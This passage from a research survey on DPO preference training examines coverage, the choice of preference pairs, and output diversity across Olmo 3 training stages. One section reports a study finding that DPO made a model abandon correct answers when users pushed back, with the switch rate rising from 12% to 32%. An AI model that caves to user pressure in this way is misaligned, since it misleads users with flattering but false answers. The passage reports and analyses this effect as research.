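Ettinger and colleagues also compared the SFT and DPO models over repeated attempts at the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The DPO model had the higher pass@k at every number of attempts up to 32, even though its output had lower entropy (its token choices were more predictable). They conclude that DPO extended the range of problems the model could solve, rather than only turning existing pass@k into pass@1.

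This result is evidence against the view that DPO always gives up coverage for first-try accuracy, and against treating low entropy as a sign of lost coverage. DPO did more than sharpen the model here, because the pairs added information from two other models.

The DPO model's higher pass@32 doesn't show that it found new solutions. Training may only have made rare solutions more common, and a solution that appears in 5% of attempts instead of 1% would raise pass@32 on that problem from 28% to 81%. To rule this out, researchers would need to give the SFT model hundreds or thousands of attempts at the problems that only the DPO model solved. Each AIME year also has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises pass@32 by 3.3 points. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to reveal a crossover like those in the RLVR studies.

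A higher pass@k should make a model a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which needs some correct attempts to reward. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by running 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7-billion-parameter model, starting from either the SFT or the DPO checkpoint.

| Training | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
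| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The model that had gone through DPO scored higher on eight of the ten benchmarks. The other model led by half a point or less on IFEval and a set of logic puzzles. RLVR added 1.8 points to the average when it started from SFT, but only 1.4 when it started from DPO. DPO therefore raised the model's scores, and most of that gain remained after RLVR, but there is no sign that it helped the model learn more from RLVR. The scores come from single evaluation runs, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

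### Supplied solutions for problems the model never solves

In *TaoSR1*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the shopping site Taobao to grade how well a product matches a search, on a four-grade scale. After SFT on written-out reasoning, the model gave the right grade in 67.4% of single attempts, and at least once in five attempts in 81.7% of cases. For problems on which every sampled attempt failed, they took correct solutions from a stronger model.

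They built two kinds of preference pairs. When at least one of the model's sampled answers was right, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. When every answer was wrong, they asked DeepSeek-R1 for a solution and paired it with one of the model's wrong answers, which produced usable pairs for about half of these cases.

Pairs of the model's own answers can make it more consistent on cases it already solves sometimes. Only pairs with a supplied solution give a direct signal on cases it never solves, so they have the best chance of raising coverage. That signal may not carry over to what the model writes, though, because the model would rarely produce the supplied solution itself. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, pairs with outside solutions did worse than pairs of the model's own answers. The supplied solutions in TaoSR1 were also flawed, because DeepSeek-R1 was shown the correct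 grade before it wrote the reasoning, and the reasoning often contradicted that grade.

DPO raised single-attempt accuracy to 75.5%, which is still below the 81.7% that the model had reached with five attempts before DPO. The whole gain could therefore have come from cases the model already solved sometimes. Dong and colleagues credit the supplied solutions with giving the model knowledge that it couldn't get from its own samples. Their evidence is that a version trained with DPO and then reinforcement learning beat one trained with reinforcement learning alone, but only by 67.1 to 66.8 on a measure that averages performance over the four grades. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the supplied solutions, because DPO used them together with the other pairs.

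### Does the chosen or the rejected answer matter more?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, which seems to contradict delta learning. The researchers used a reward model to sort five answers to each prompt into quality levels, then varied the quality of either the chosen or the rejected answer while holding the other fixed. All runs started from an 8-billion-parameter SFT model with a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 12.7%.

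On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected answer was always the worst, improving the chosen answer from the second-worst level to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best, lowering the rejected answer from the second-best level to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. In a further test with identical chosen answers, widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers added about one point.

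In contrast, Ettinger and colleagues had to make the rejected answers worse. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without written-out reasoning, they first had GPT-4.1 judge answers from a pool of capable models. Training on these pairs gave an average score of 55.4 over nine benchmarks, no better than their older data. They suspected that the chosen and rejected answers were both too good to differ usefully. Adding weaker models to the pool and always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer raised the average to 57.4. Combining these pairs with pairs from the two Qwen models raised it to 60.4.

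The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Olmo 3's score on AlpacaEval 2 barely changed when the rejected answers got worse (from 47.5 to 47.0), so changing the rejected answers had little effect on this benchmark in either study. Olmo 3's gains came mainly in reasoning, science questions and programming.

The studies also differed in how much the model could still gain from imitation. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, SFT on the best answers alone raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, so the model still had a lot to learn this way. DPO with the same chosen answers, and rejected answers sampled from the model as it trained, reached 37.6%. The formula explains why the two results were so close. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta=1$, then $p_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the target is the distribution of the chosen answers. For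 Olmo 3, imitation had stopped helping, and the rejected answers came from a much weaker model, so the target differed from the distribution of the chosen answers.

When DPO works like imitation, the chosen answers limit peak performance, so the obvious way to raise it is to use better chosen answers. Training on the contrast between two other models' answers could in principle take a model past both of them, but there is little evidence that this happens. In the first Olmo 3 comparison, the DPO model beat Qwen3-32B on only one of the ten benchmarks, a programming test, by 0.6 points.

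### Which prompts are worth using?

Pairs also depend on the prompts, and two studies give opposite advice on which prompts to choose. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, found that prompts work best when the model's answers to them differ widely in quality. They drew five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, then used a reward model to estimate the probability that each answer would beat each of the others. The variance of these probabilities, which they called preference variance, was their measure of how much the answers differed. They proved that a prompt with low preference variance can produce only a small training update.

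In most comparisons, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat training on either the lowest half or a random half. With prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, a Llama model's length-corrected win rate was 36.2% with the highest half, 32.9% with the lowest and 33.6% with the random half. Another test used existing preference labels. Training on only the tenth of the prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Stopping the full run early would not have closed the gap, because its best checkpoint also scored 32.5%.

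*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on prompts whose answers received similar grades gave better results on every benchmark than training on prompts whose grades varied more. The leads were 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard, a similar test. The answers to each prompt came from several different models, and another model graded them from 0 to 9. The paper argues that prompts with low variance in grades teach a model to make fine distinctions.

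Guo and colleagues measured how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary, which is the spread that consistency depends on, while He and colleagues measured how much several models differ from one another. If one model always solves a difficult mathematics problem and four others never do, the variance between models is high. But if the model in training is one of those four, its answers may all be equally wrong. Both findings could therefore be true. Researchers could test this by calculating both variances for the same prompts.

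The variance of the model's own answers is the more useful guide to which pairs lift the floor. When variance is high, the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, so training can make the bad answers rarer without teaching the model anything new. Differences between models are harder to interpret. The Olmo 3 results show that a large gap between the models that write the pairs can help, although He and colleagues recommend moderate gaps.

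### Changes in traits that nobody scored

When two models write all the chosen and rejected answers, DPO can amplify any difference between the models, not just differences in quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Olmo 3 Instruct. Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data included pairs from the same two Qwen models that wrote the pairs for Olmo 3 Think, but with written-out reasoning turned off.

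In one test, a user challenged the model's correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, for example by telling the model that it was wrong and should admit its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO, and later reinforcement learning didn't reverse the increase.

The pairs from the two Qwen models caused most of the increase. Training on them alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 had less than half the effect of the full dataset. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. They also trained 15 models on pairs from different combinations of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the rates of the two models that supplied the pairs explained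 76% of the variation in the trained models. This is what we would expect from the formula for the target distribution, which depends on the ratio between chosen and rejected answers.

Developers would have been unlikely to find the problem by reading the data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and the model didn't give up a correct answer under pressure in any of them. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast between the two models mattered more than the content of the chosen answers.

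The change would not have shown up on an ordinary benchmark either. The model's accuracy on MMLU, the source of the 1,000 multiple-choice questions, rose from 67.1% to 69.1% during the same DPO stage. Its first answers improved slightly on average, but it became much less likely to keep a correct answer after an objection. The preference pairs that raised its average score therefore also lowered the floor for users who question its answers.

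## Is a narrower distribution the removal of bad answers or the loss of good ones?

Training on preferences usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Researchers first documented this for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Kirk and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text and found that PPO produced less varied summaries than SFT. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) compared customer personas and product reviews written by models before and after preference training. It concluded that base models may suit creative work better, while preference-trained models suit work that needs consistency.

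Narrowing the distribution removes both bad and good answers, in proportions that depend heavily on the task and on what earlier training had already removed. Some researchers see this as quality control, because much of the lost variety was answers nobody wanted, while others see a real loss because good answers disappear too.

### Scores and answers can narrow separately

Suppose a parent keeps asking a model for a bedtime story. Half the stories are about dragons and half about trains, and on either subject, half score 4 and half score 8. If a round of training raises the weak stories to 7, the scores range only from 7 to 8, but the parent still gets as many train stories as dragon stories. If the training instead removes the train stories, and the dragon stories still score 4 or 8 equally often, the model covers half as many subjects but its score distribution is the same.

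A measure of output diversity might not detect a narrower range of scores, and a judge's scores would not show a loss of variety in the answers. The two occur together only when some kinds of answer are better than others. Losing the train stories would have raised the lowest scores if those stories had been the weak ones, or lowered the highest scores if they had been the best.

### How much diversity does each stage remove?

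*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured diversity at each stage of training in 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Each model gave 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, and the researchers removed any written-out reasoning before comparing them.

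Their main measure uses a separate model that turns each answer into a list of numbers, $e_i$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Diversity is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of the $K=16$ answers:

$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A value of 0 means that the measure detects no difference in meaning between the answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

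| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The Think model learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples generated by just two other models, and this SFT stage removed most of its diversity. Instruct starts from the Think SFT model and repeats SFT on answers from a wider range of sources. That second round raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, so SFT can widen a distribution as well as narrow it.

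DPO then had more to remove in Instruct than in Think. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains most of the difference between the 4-point drop in Think and the 23-point drop in Instruct. But DPO removed a larger share of what remained in Instruct, more than a third compared with about a tenth in Think. The Instruct preference data also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models, which may account for part of the gap.

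Results on individual tasks vary widely around the averages. In Instruct, DPO reduced diversity by 63 points on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a short program does, and by 53 on news summaries, but increased it by 21 on GSM8K. In Think, DPO slightly increased diversity on two mathematics tasks and one programming task.

Much of this narrowing is hard to see in the wording, because the final model tells much the same story in different words. Over the full Think sequence, the variety of words and phrases in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

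### Separating removed errors from lost variety

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity twice, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones. If training only removes errors, the first figure falls and the second stays put. The share of the fall that remains among correct answers is

$$\frac{D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{before}}-D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{after}}}{D_{\text{all}}^{\text{before}}-D_{\text{all}}^{\text{after}}}$$

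They treat this share as genuine narrowing and the rest as quality control. From the base model to the end of training, they put genuine narrowing at 83% on IFEval, 57–64% on the mathematics tasks and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They report 38% in the text for MBPP, another programming test, but the diversity scores in their table imply more than 60% for both final models.

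Those shares cover the whole training sequence. Comparing the Instruct model just before and just after DPO isolates the DPO stage.

| Task | Diversity, all answers | Diversity, correct answers | Single-attempt accuracy | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.105 → 0.141 | 0.098 → 0.137 | 73% → 77% | 95.4% → 96.2% |
| MATH algebra | 0.132 → 0.071 | 0.110 → 0.067 | 56% → 51% | 83.2% → 81.6% |
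| MATH geometry | 0.179 → 0.096 | 0.140 → 0.082 | 26% → 23% | 61.0% → 54.9% |
| HumanEval | 0.112 → 0.095 | 0.109 → 0.095 | 63% → 73% | 96.3% → 97.0% |
| MBPP | 0.111 → 0.073 | 0.098 → 0.059 | 32% → 33% | 54.8% → 53.6% |
| IFEval | 0.172 → 0.154 | 0.171 → 0.155 | 79% → 79% | 90.6% → 89.6% |

On the five tasks where diversity fell, about 70% or more of the fall remains when only correct answers are counted. This includes HumanEval, although removed errors explain nearly all the narrowing there over the full sequence. SFT had already cut HumanEval diversity from 0.411 to 0.112, presumably by removing most of the base model's broken programs, so DPO had few erratic errors left to remove. In this lineage, quality control describes SFT on programming tasks fairly well, but it describes DPO poorly.

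After DPO, correct programs on MBPP were much more alike, but accuracy and coverage hardly changed. On geometry the loss was real, because diversity, accuracy and coverage all fell, and the model failed all 16 attempts on about 29 more of the 479 problems. This isn't a general effect of DPO, since geometry coverage rose from 59.5% to 61.6% in the Think lineage.

The split between removing errors and reducing diversity among correct answers is only approximate. This diversity can be measured only on problems where the model gives at least two correct answers, so a weak model's figure comes mainly from problems that are easy for it. When accuracy changes, the set of problems included in the figure changes too.

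Whether correct answers become less varied also depends on how variety is measured. Karouzos and colleagues compared correct MBPP programs by their syntax trees, which record how a program's parts fit together. By this measure, variety rose after DPO, from 0.68 to 0.78 in Instruct and from 0.53 to 0.61 in Think. Variety in the programs' apparent meaning, measured with a model trained to represent code, fell in Instruct and rose in Think.

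### What narrowing costs when people draw many answers

A lack of alternatives can matter to someone who draws several answers and combines them, though it doesn't affect someone who takes only one. The simplest way to combine answers is majority voting, which means sampling several and keeping the most common final result. It needs no judge or answer key.

Majority voting works when correct attempts agree and wrong ones disagree. Suppose two models each answer a problem correctly 40% of the time. If the first model's errors scatter over many different numbers, the correct number will win nearly every large vote. If the second model makes the same mistake in the other 60% of its attempts, that mistake will usually win, and a vote among 16 answers will be right only about 21% of the time (with ties broken at random).

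On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56% to 80%, but raised the final Think model's by only 0.4 points, from 93.0% to 93.4%. This compares a base model with one that has gone through every training stage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. The Think model also had at most 7 points to gain, and a single answer from it was right more often than the base model's vote over 16. Its users lost little except the chance to raise accuracy further by drawing more answers.

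Comparing models with equal accuracy is fairer. On MATH algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% of problems in a single attempt. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model, whose correct answers were about half as diverse. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity among correct answers determines how much a model gains from repeated sampling. But voting counts only final results, and correct solutions to an algebra problem normally end in the same one, so variety among them can't add votes directly. More likely, it indicates that the model takes different routes to an answer, which makes it less likely to repeat the same mistake.

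On CRUXEval, DPO alone barely changed single-attempt accuracy in Instruct, from 32.4% to 32.9%, but cut diversity by more than two-thirds. Majority-vote accuracy fell from 43.5% to 40.0%, while pass@16 rose from 73.6% to 84.5%. After DPO, the right answer appeared at least once on more problems but was the most common answer on fewer. On GSM8K, by contrast, DPO raised majority-vote accuracy from 84.4% to 86.4%. The effect of narrower output therefore varies, even for people who draw many answers.

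The same study also found an apparent trade-off on HumanEval. The final Think model solved 87.7% of problems per attempt and the final Instruct model 81.2%, but with 16 attempts Instruct led by 98.2% to 95.7%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think's extra attempts repeating the same solutions. However, the lead amounts to about four problems, and their main diversity measure scores Instruct lower than Think (0.093 against 0.117). Only the measures designed for code show Instruct's correct programs as more varied. The comparison is also between two complete training sequences, so it doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. Within Instruct, DPO raised both pass@1 and pass@16 on HumanEval, as the table above shows.

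Narrowing does the most harm when the model's most common answer is wrong. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. Majority voting lowered accuracy on these questions for every model, including the base model, because the most common answer was so often the misconception.

### Counting different answers that are good enough

Shypula and colleagues object to measuring diversity without regard to quality, since random strings of characters would score highest. They propose "effective semantic diversity", which counts only answers that reach some standard and differ in meaning. For a set of $K$ answers, it is

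$$\frac{\text{number of distinct valid answers}}{K}$$

The answer depends partly on how many of a model's answers are valid and how many of those are distinct. If half are valid and 80% of those are distinct, 40% of the model's output is both. If training raises the valid share to 90% but only half of those answers are distinct, the figure rises to 45%. The valid answers are more repetitive, but a user who draws the same number of answers gets more different valid ones.

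Shypula and colleagues wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks so that they could apply the definition without a judge. Each task specifies the form of the input but not what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they produce identical outputs on all the inputs. The researchers drew 32 programs per task from Llama models at different stages of training, using three styles of prompt.

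Preference-trained models had higher effective diversity than SFT models, by 0.77 standard deviations. Among valid programs alone, they produced more duplicates, so the gain came from producing more valid programs. But this comparison pools DPO with reinforcement learning, which had a much larger effect. For DPO alone, the gain was 0.39 standard deviations and not statistically significant ($p=0.27$). Measures that ignore validity, such as variety of syntax, fell clearly after DPO. The programming results suggest that DPO made programs look more alike without a detectable change in how many different working programs a user gets.

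The researchers also had the models write stories for 100 prompts. A GPT-4.1-mini judge rated each story's quality and how much pairs of stories overlapped in theme, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a measure of effective diversity. They report that DPO increased this measure by 0.96 standard deviations, a large gain, but their raw scores don't support this. Across the twelve combinations of model and prompt style that allow a direct comparison, effective diversity averaged 16.9 both before and after DPO, rising in six and falling in six. In the same combinations, diversity without the quality adjustment fell from about 59 to 42, while quality scores generally rose. The evidence suggests that, for stories as for programs, the gain in quality roughly offset the loss of diversity.

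The threshold for programs is also low, because a program only has to run. Effective diversity measures how many acceptable options someone has, not how good the best one is, so a model could replace its most ingenious programs with dull but distinct ones without changing its score.

### What judges' scores show about summaries and dialogue

A study could settle the question directly for graded work by having a judge score many answers per prompt before and after DPO, then publishing the whole distribution or the expected best of $n$. Few if any studies do this. Most report a mean or a win rate. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) gives the highest score among 1 to 10 answers, but it compares a new training method with training on reward alone, not a model before and after DPO.

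The closest evidence on this question is a set of summary statistics from Karouzos and colleagues. GPT-4.1-mini graded the Olmo 3 models from 1 to 10 on WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SFT | 7.2 | 1.9 | 8 |
| Instruct, DPO | 7.6 | 1.7 | 8 |
| Think, SFT | 7.2 | 2.1 | 8 |
| Think, DPO | 7.5 | 2.0 | 8 |

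In both lineages, DPO raised the mean, slightly reduced the spread and left the median at 8. This is roughly what we would expect if the worst answers became rarer. But the median of whole-number grades can stay the same even when many grades change, and a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to distinguish the best answers. The standard deviation also combines variation between repeated answers with differences between prompts.

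A drop in diversity alone is little guide to whether summaries got better or worse. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, DPO cut the Instruct model's diversity from 0.223 to 0.075, while its win rate against reference summaries rose from 20% to 95%. The Think model's diversity on the same articles also fell, from 0.083 to 0.059, but its win rate dropped from 97% to 92%.

In the original DPO experiments on dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues found that single answers from their DPO model did about as well as, or better than, the best of 128 answers from a fine-tuned model. On summaries, DPO reached a higher maximum win rate than best-of-n. So DPO can make a typical answer about as good as one that previously took many samples to find. To tell whether the best answers also improved or got worse, we would need to compare the best of 128 answers from each model.

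### Are narrower stories worse stories?

The case for a real loss is strongest in fiction, since readers may want variety for its own sake. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) found that, in story writing, models trained with ordinary DPO or SFT earned a higher average reward than the model they started from but used a noticeably smaller range of words.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what kinds of variety disappear. At every stage of training, they gave a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model the openings of published stories and had it write five continuations of each. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's style varied about six times as much from one story to the next as the human authors' did. After SFT it varied 0.84 times as much as theirs, and after DPO 0.49 times as much.

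Comparing one model with many human authors could exaggerate the problem, because any single author has a narrower range than a whole magazine. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the five continuations of the same opening with one another. Variation among them fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and to around 40% after DPO, so DPO itself had a large effect here.

Li and colleagues consider whether this is just what a good editor does, cutting excess and making the style consistent. They reject the idea for two reasons. First, they argue that the model overshoots. Sentences expressing conflict made up about 20% of the human continuations, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. They say this leaves the final model further from human writing than the base model was, but in percentage points it is closer (12.5 below, versus 27 above). Their second argument is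 more persuasive. Professional editors had worked on the *New Yorker* stories, yet each stage up to and including DPO moved the model's style further from that of the stories.

Still, Li and colleagues had no readers rate the stories, and they make no claim about quality. Karouzos and colleagues did use a judge, which preferred the narrower models. On creative-writing prompts, DPO reduced the Instruct model's diversity from 0.276 to 0.225 and raised its win rate against the base model from 93% to 97%. However, the judge compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalise a model for producing nearly the same story 16 times.

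An experiment with poetry suggests how a model whose answers are worse on average could still produce the best one. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had people rank poems in sets of 15. The base model's poems had the worst median rank for preference, at 10.5, yet one of them came first in one of the four contests. A base-model poem also came first for originality in every contest. One of the trained models would have been a better choice for someone who wanted a single poem, but a person willing to read all 15 would have had a reason to include the base model's. Four contests are very few, and the trained models had gone through more than DPO, so the experiment can't show whether DPO itself removes the occasional best poem.

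## Can the training objective be changed to favour the floor or the top?

The standard objective is average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Researchers have proposed changes that favour either the bottom or the top of the score distribution instead. Changing the sampling temperature of an ordinary DPO model is an alternative to each of these changes and takes much less compute.

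Suppose a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem whose answer is either right or wrong. A small increase in $p$ raises accuracy by the same amount, but it raises pass@4 by $4(1-p)^3$ times as much and pass^4 by $4p^3$ times as much. These factors are 3.4 and 0.0005 at $p=5\%$, and 0.004 and 2.9 at $p=90\%$. An objective that favours the top therefore directs training towards problems the model rarely solves, and one that favours the floor towards problems it nearly always solves.

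### A separate weight for entropy

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})-H(\pi)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the model often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. Standard DPO gives both the same weight, $\beta$. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply the weight on entropy by a new parameter, $\alpha$. Their method, H-DPO, keeps the DPO loss from the first section but replaces each log-ratio $g(y)$ with

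$$g_\alpha(y)=\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary DPO. Slocum and colleagues' soft preference learning has the same loss, with $\alpha\beta$ written as a single parameter. In both cases the ideal model has probabilities proportional to $(\pi^*)^{1/\alpha}$, where $\pi^*$ is the standard optimum. So $\alpha$ acts as a temperature on whole answers, spreading the probability out when it is above 1 and concentrating it when it is below 1.

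Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical geometry and 40% use coordinates. If the reference model uses both equally often and $\beta=0.1$, a model at the standard optimum uses coordinates only 1.7% of the time, and the chance of at least one coordinate solution in ten attempts is 16%. With $\alpha=2$, the share rises to 12% and the chance to 71%. This helps if only coordinates work, but if only classical geometry works, success on a single attempt falls from 98% to 88%.

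A higher $\alpha$ favours rare answers whether they are excellent or terrible. In the three-answer example from the section on theory, $\alpha=2$ lowers the average score from 6.6 to 6.0 and raises the chance of the worst answer from 5% to 14%. Someone who can recognise and discard bad answers may accept this, but a higher $\alpha$ makes little sense for someone who takes the first answer.

### Opposite advice on mathematics

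Slocum and colleagues gave each model 128 attempts at problems from GSM8K and MATH. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but soft preference learning overtook it on hard problems as the number of attempts grew. On the hard GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts, soft preference learning led ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a higher temperature by 4%. Soft preference learning needed 84 attempts to match ordinary DPO's result with 128, and 106 to match the higher-temperature version's. The hard problems were only part of a sample of 200, so a 4% lead may amount to a handful of problems or fewer.

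Omura and colleagues recommend the opposite change for mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with three seeds and found that an $\alpha$ slightly below 1 raised average scores.

| | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO ($\alpha=1$) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 |
| H-DPO, $\alpha=0.95$ | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 |
| H-DPO, $\alpha=0.9$ | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 |
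| H-DPO, $\alpha=0.8$ | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 |

The gain on GSM8K is no larger than the variation between seeds, which was about 2 points. The gain on HumanEval at $\alpha=0.95$ is more reliable, because scores there varied by only about 0.4 points between seeds.

They also measured pass@k at several temperatures. On GSM8K, lower values of $\alpha$ generally gave higher coverage than ordinary DPO, even though a lower $\alpha$ makes the model less varied at a given temperature. A model trained with a lower $\alpha$ also tolerates higher temperatures. Ordinary DPO had its best coverage at a temperature of 0.5 for most values of $k$, while the model with $\alpha=0.8$ did best at a temperature of 1 when $k$ was large. On HumanEval, a low $\alpha$ made almost no difference at large $k$, and $\alpha=1.1$ gave better coverage than ordinary DPO for $k$ above 100.

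Omura and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of task. A mathematics problem has one correct answer and needs precise reasoning, whereas many different programs can pass the same tests. Slocum and colleagues found both patterns within mathematics, which suggests that difficulty matters too. Concentrating on a model's most likely answers helps when it can already solve a problem in a few attempts, but when even dozens of attempts usually fail, those answers are probably wrong.

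### How much of this can temperature do?

Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, which can ruin long answers. If each token has a 0.1% chance of sending an answer off course, and a higher temperature raises that to 0.5%, the chance of at least one such error in 300 tokens rises from 26% to 78%. Slocum and colleagues argue that a temperature on whole answers avoids this problem because the best answers remain the most likely. The formula alone doesn't guarantee an advantage, though, because the two kinds of temperature would produce exactly the same distribution if a model drew each token independently.

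The case for retraining therefore rests on experiments. For chat, Slocum and colleagues paired three measures of quality with three of diversity. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's temperature in all nine pairs. When they also considered samplers that raise the temperature but discard very unlikely tokens, it gave the best trade-off in only six. Those samplers are worth trying before retraining a model for variety.

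Results at different temperatures can also indicate whether retraining is worthwhile. Omura and colleagues suggest training an ordinary DPO model and testing it at several temperatures. They recommend a lower $\alpha$ if the model does better at temperatures below 1, and a higher $\alpha$ if it does worse.

### Pairing rare good answers with common bad ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are selected. For each prompt, a reward model scores a pool of the model's own answers. Answers in the top $\rho$ of the reward range count as good, and those in the bottom $\rho$ count as bad. If the rewards run from 0 to 10 and $\rho=30\%$, good answers score at least 7 and bad ones at most 3. The chosen answer is the most unusual of the good ones, and the rejected answer is the most ordinary of the bad ones. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives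 the answer a low probability, that it contains rare words, or that another model judges it different.

Unlike a higher $\alpha$, this rule raises the probability of rare answers only if they are good. However, with $\rho=30\%$ the chosen answer might score 7 when the pool contains a 10. The method therefore promotes variety among good answers, but it may do less to favour the best ones.

In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters listed five words for a story with a given title. At $\rho=30\%$, its lists were 74.6% more varied than those of an ordinary DPO model, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. When a model then wrote full stories from such lists, the loss of reward again depended on the threshold. At $\rho=10\%$, variety was about 4% higher than with DPO and reward about 1% lower. At $\rho=50\%$, variety was 30% higher and reward 7% lower.

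The method can also increase variety without lowering the average reward. When models were trained to invent characters, with new answers sampled throughout training, 54% of the attributes were distinct, compared with 9% for DPO trained in the same way, and the average reward was slightly higher. Raising the starting model's temperature didn't achieve this, because quality dropped sharply. But these experiments measured variety and average reward, so they don't show whether the best of 16 stories improved.

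### Training for the best of n

A more direct way to raise the top is to train on the expected best of $n$ answers. Suppose someone draws four answers from the ten scored in the first section and keeps the best. Improving one draw from a 2 to a 5 raises the expected best by only 0.02, because the other three draws nearly always include something better. Improving it from an 8 to a 9 raises the expected best by a full point.

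*InfAlign* (2024) gives a general method for training of this kind. It proves that, for any fixed procedure for using a model's samples, the ideal model solves the ordinary reward-and-KL problem with a transformed reward. Developers can therefore keep their existing training methods and change only the reward. The paper derives transformations for best-of-n, which depends on the top of the distribution, and for repeated attempts to get a harmful answer, which depend on the floor. It reports improvements of up to 3–8% in win rate after the procedure is applied, but win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answers were.

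*What should post-training optimize?* (2026) cites reinforcement learning methods that train directly on pass@k or on the highest of $k$ scores. These methods need several new samples per prompt as the model changes, and standard DPO doesn't generate them.

Training a model to *imitate* best-of-n would instead raise the floor more than the top if the imitation were perfect and scores were normally distributed, as the section on theory showed. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) train a model so that one sample resembles the best of $n$ from the original model. On summaries, the trained model earned high rewards across a range of temperatures.

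### Training on the worst answers

To raise the floor, a developer can maximise the average of the worst answers. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst fraction $q$ of scores $S$, it can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(S)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-S,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the score that separates the worst fraction from the rest, and only answers below it affect the second term. In the ten-score example, the worst fifth averages 2.5 for the original model, 5.5 for the trimmed model and 3.4 for the shifted model, although the last two have the same mean.

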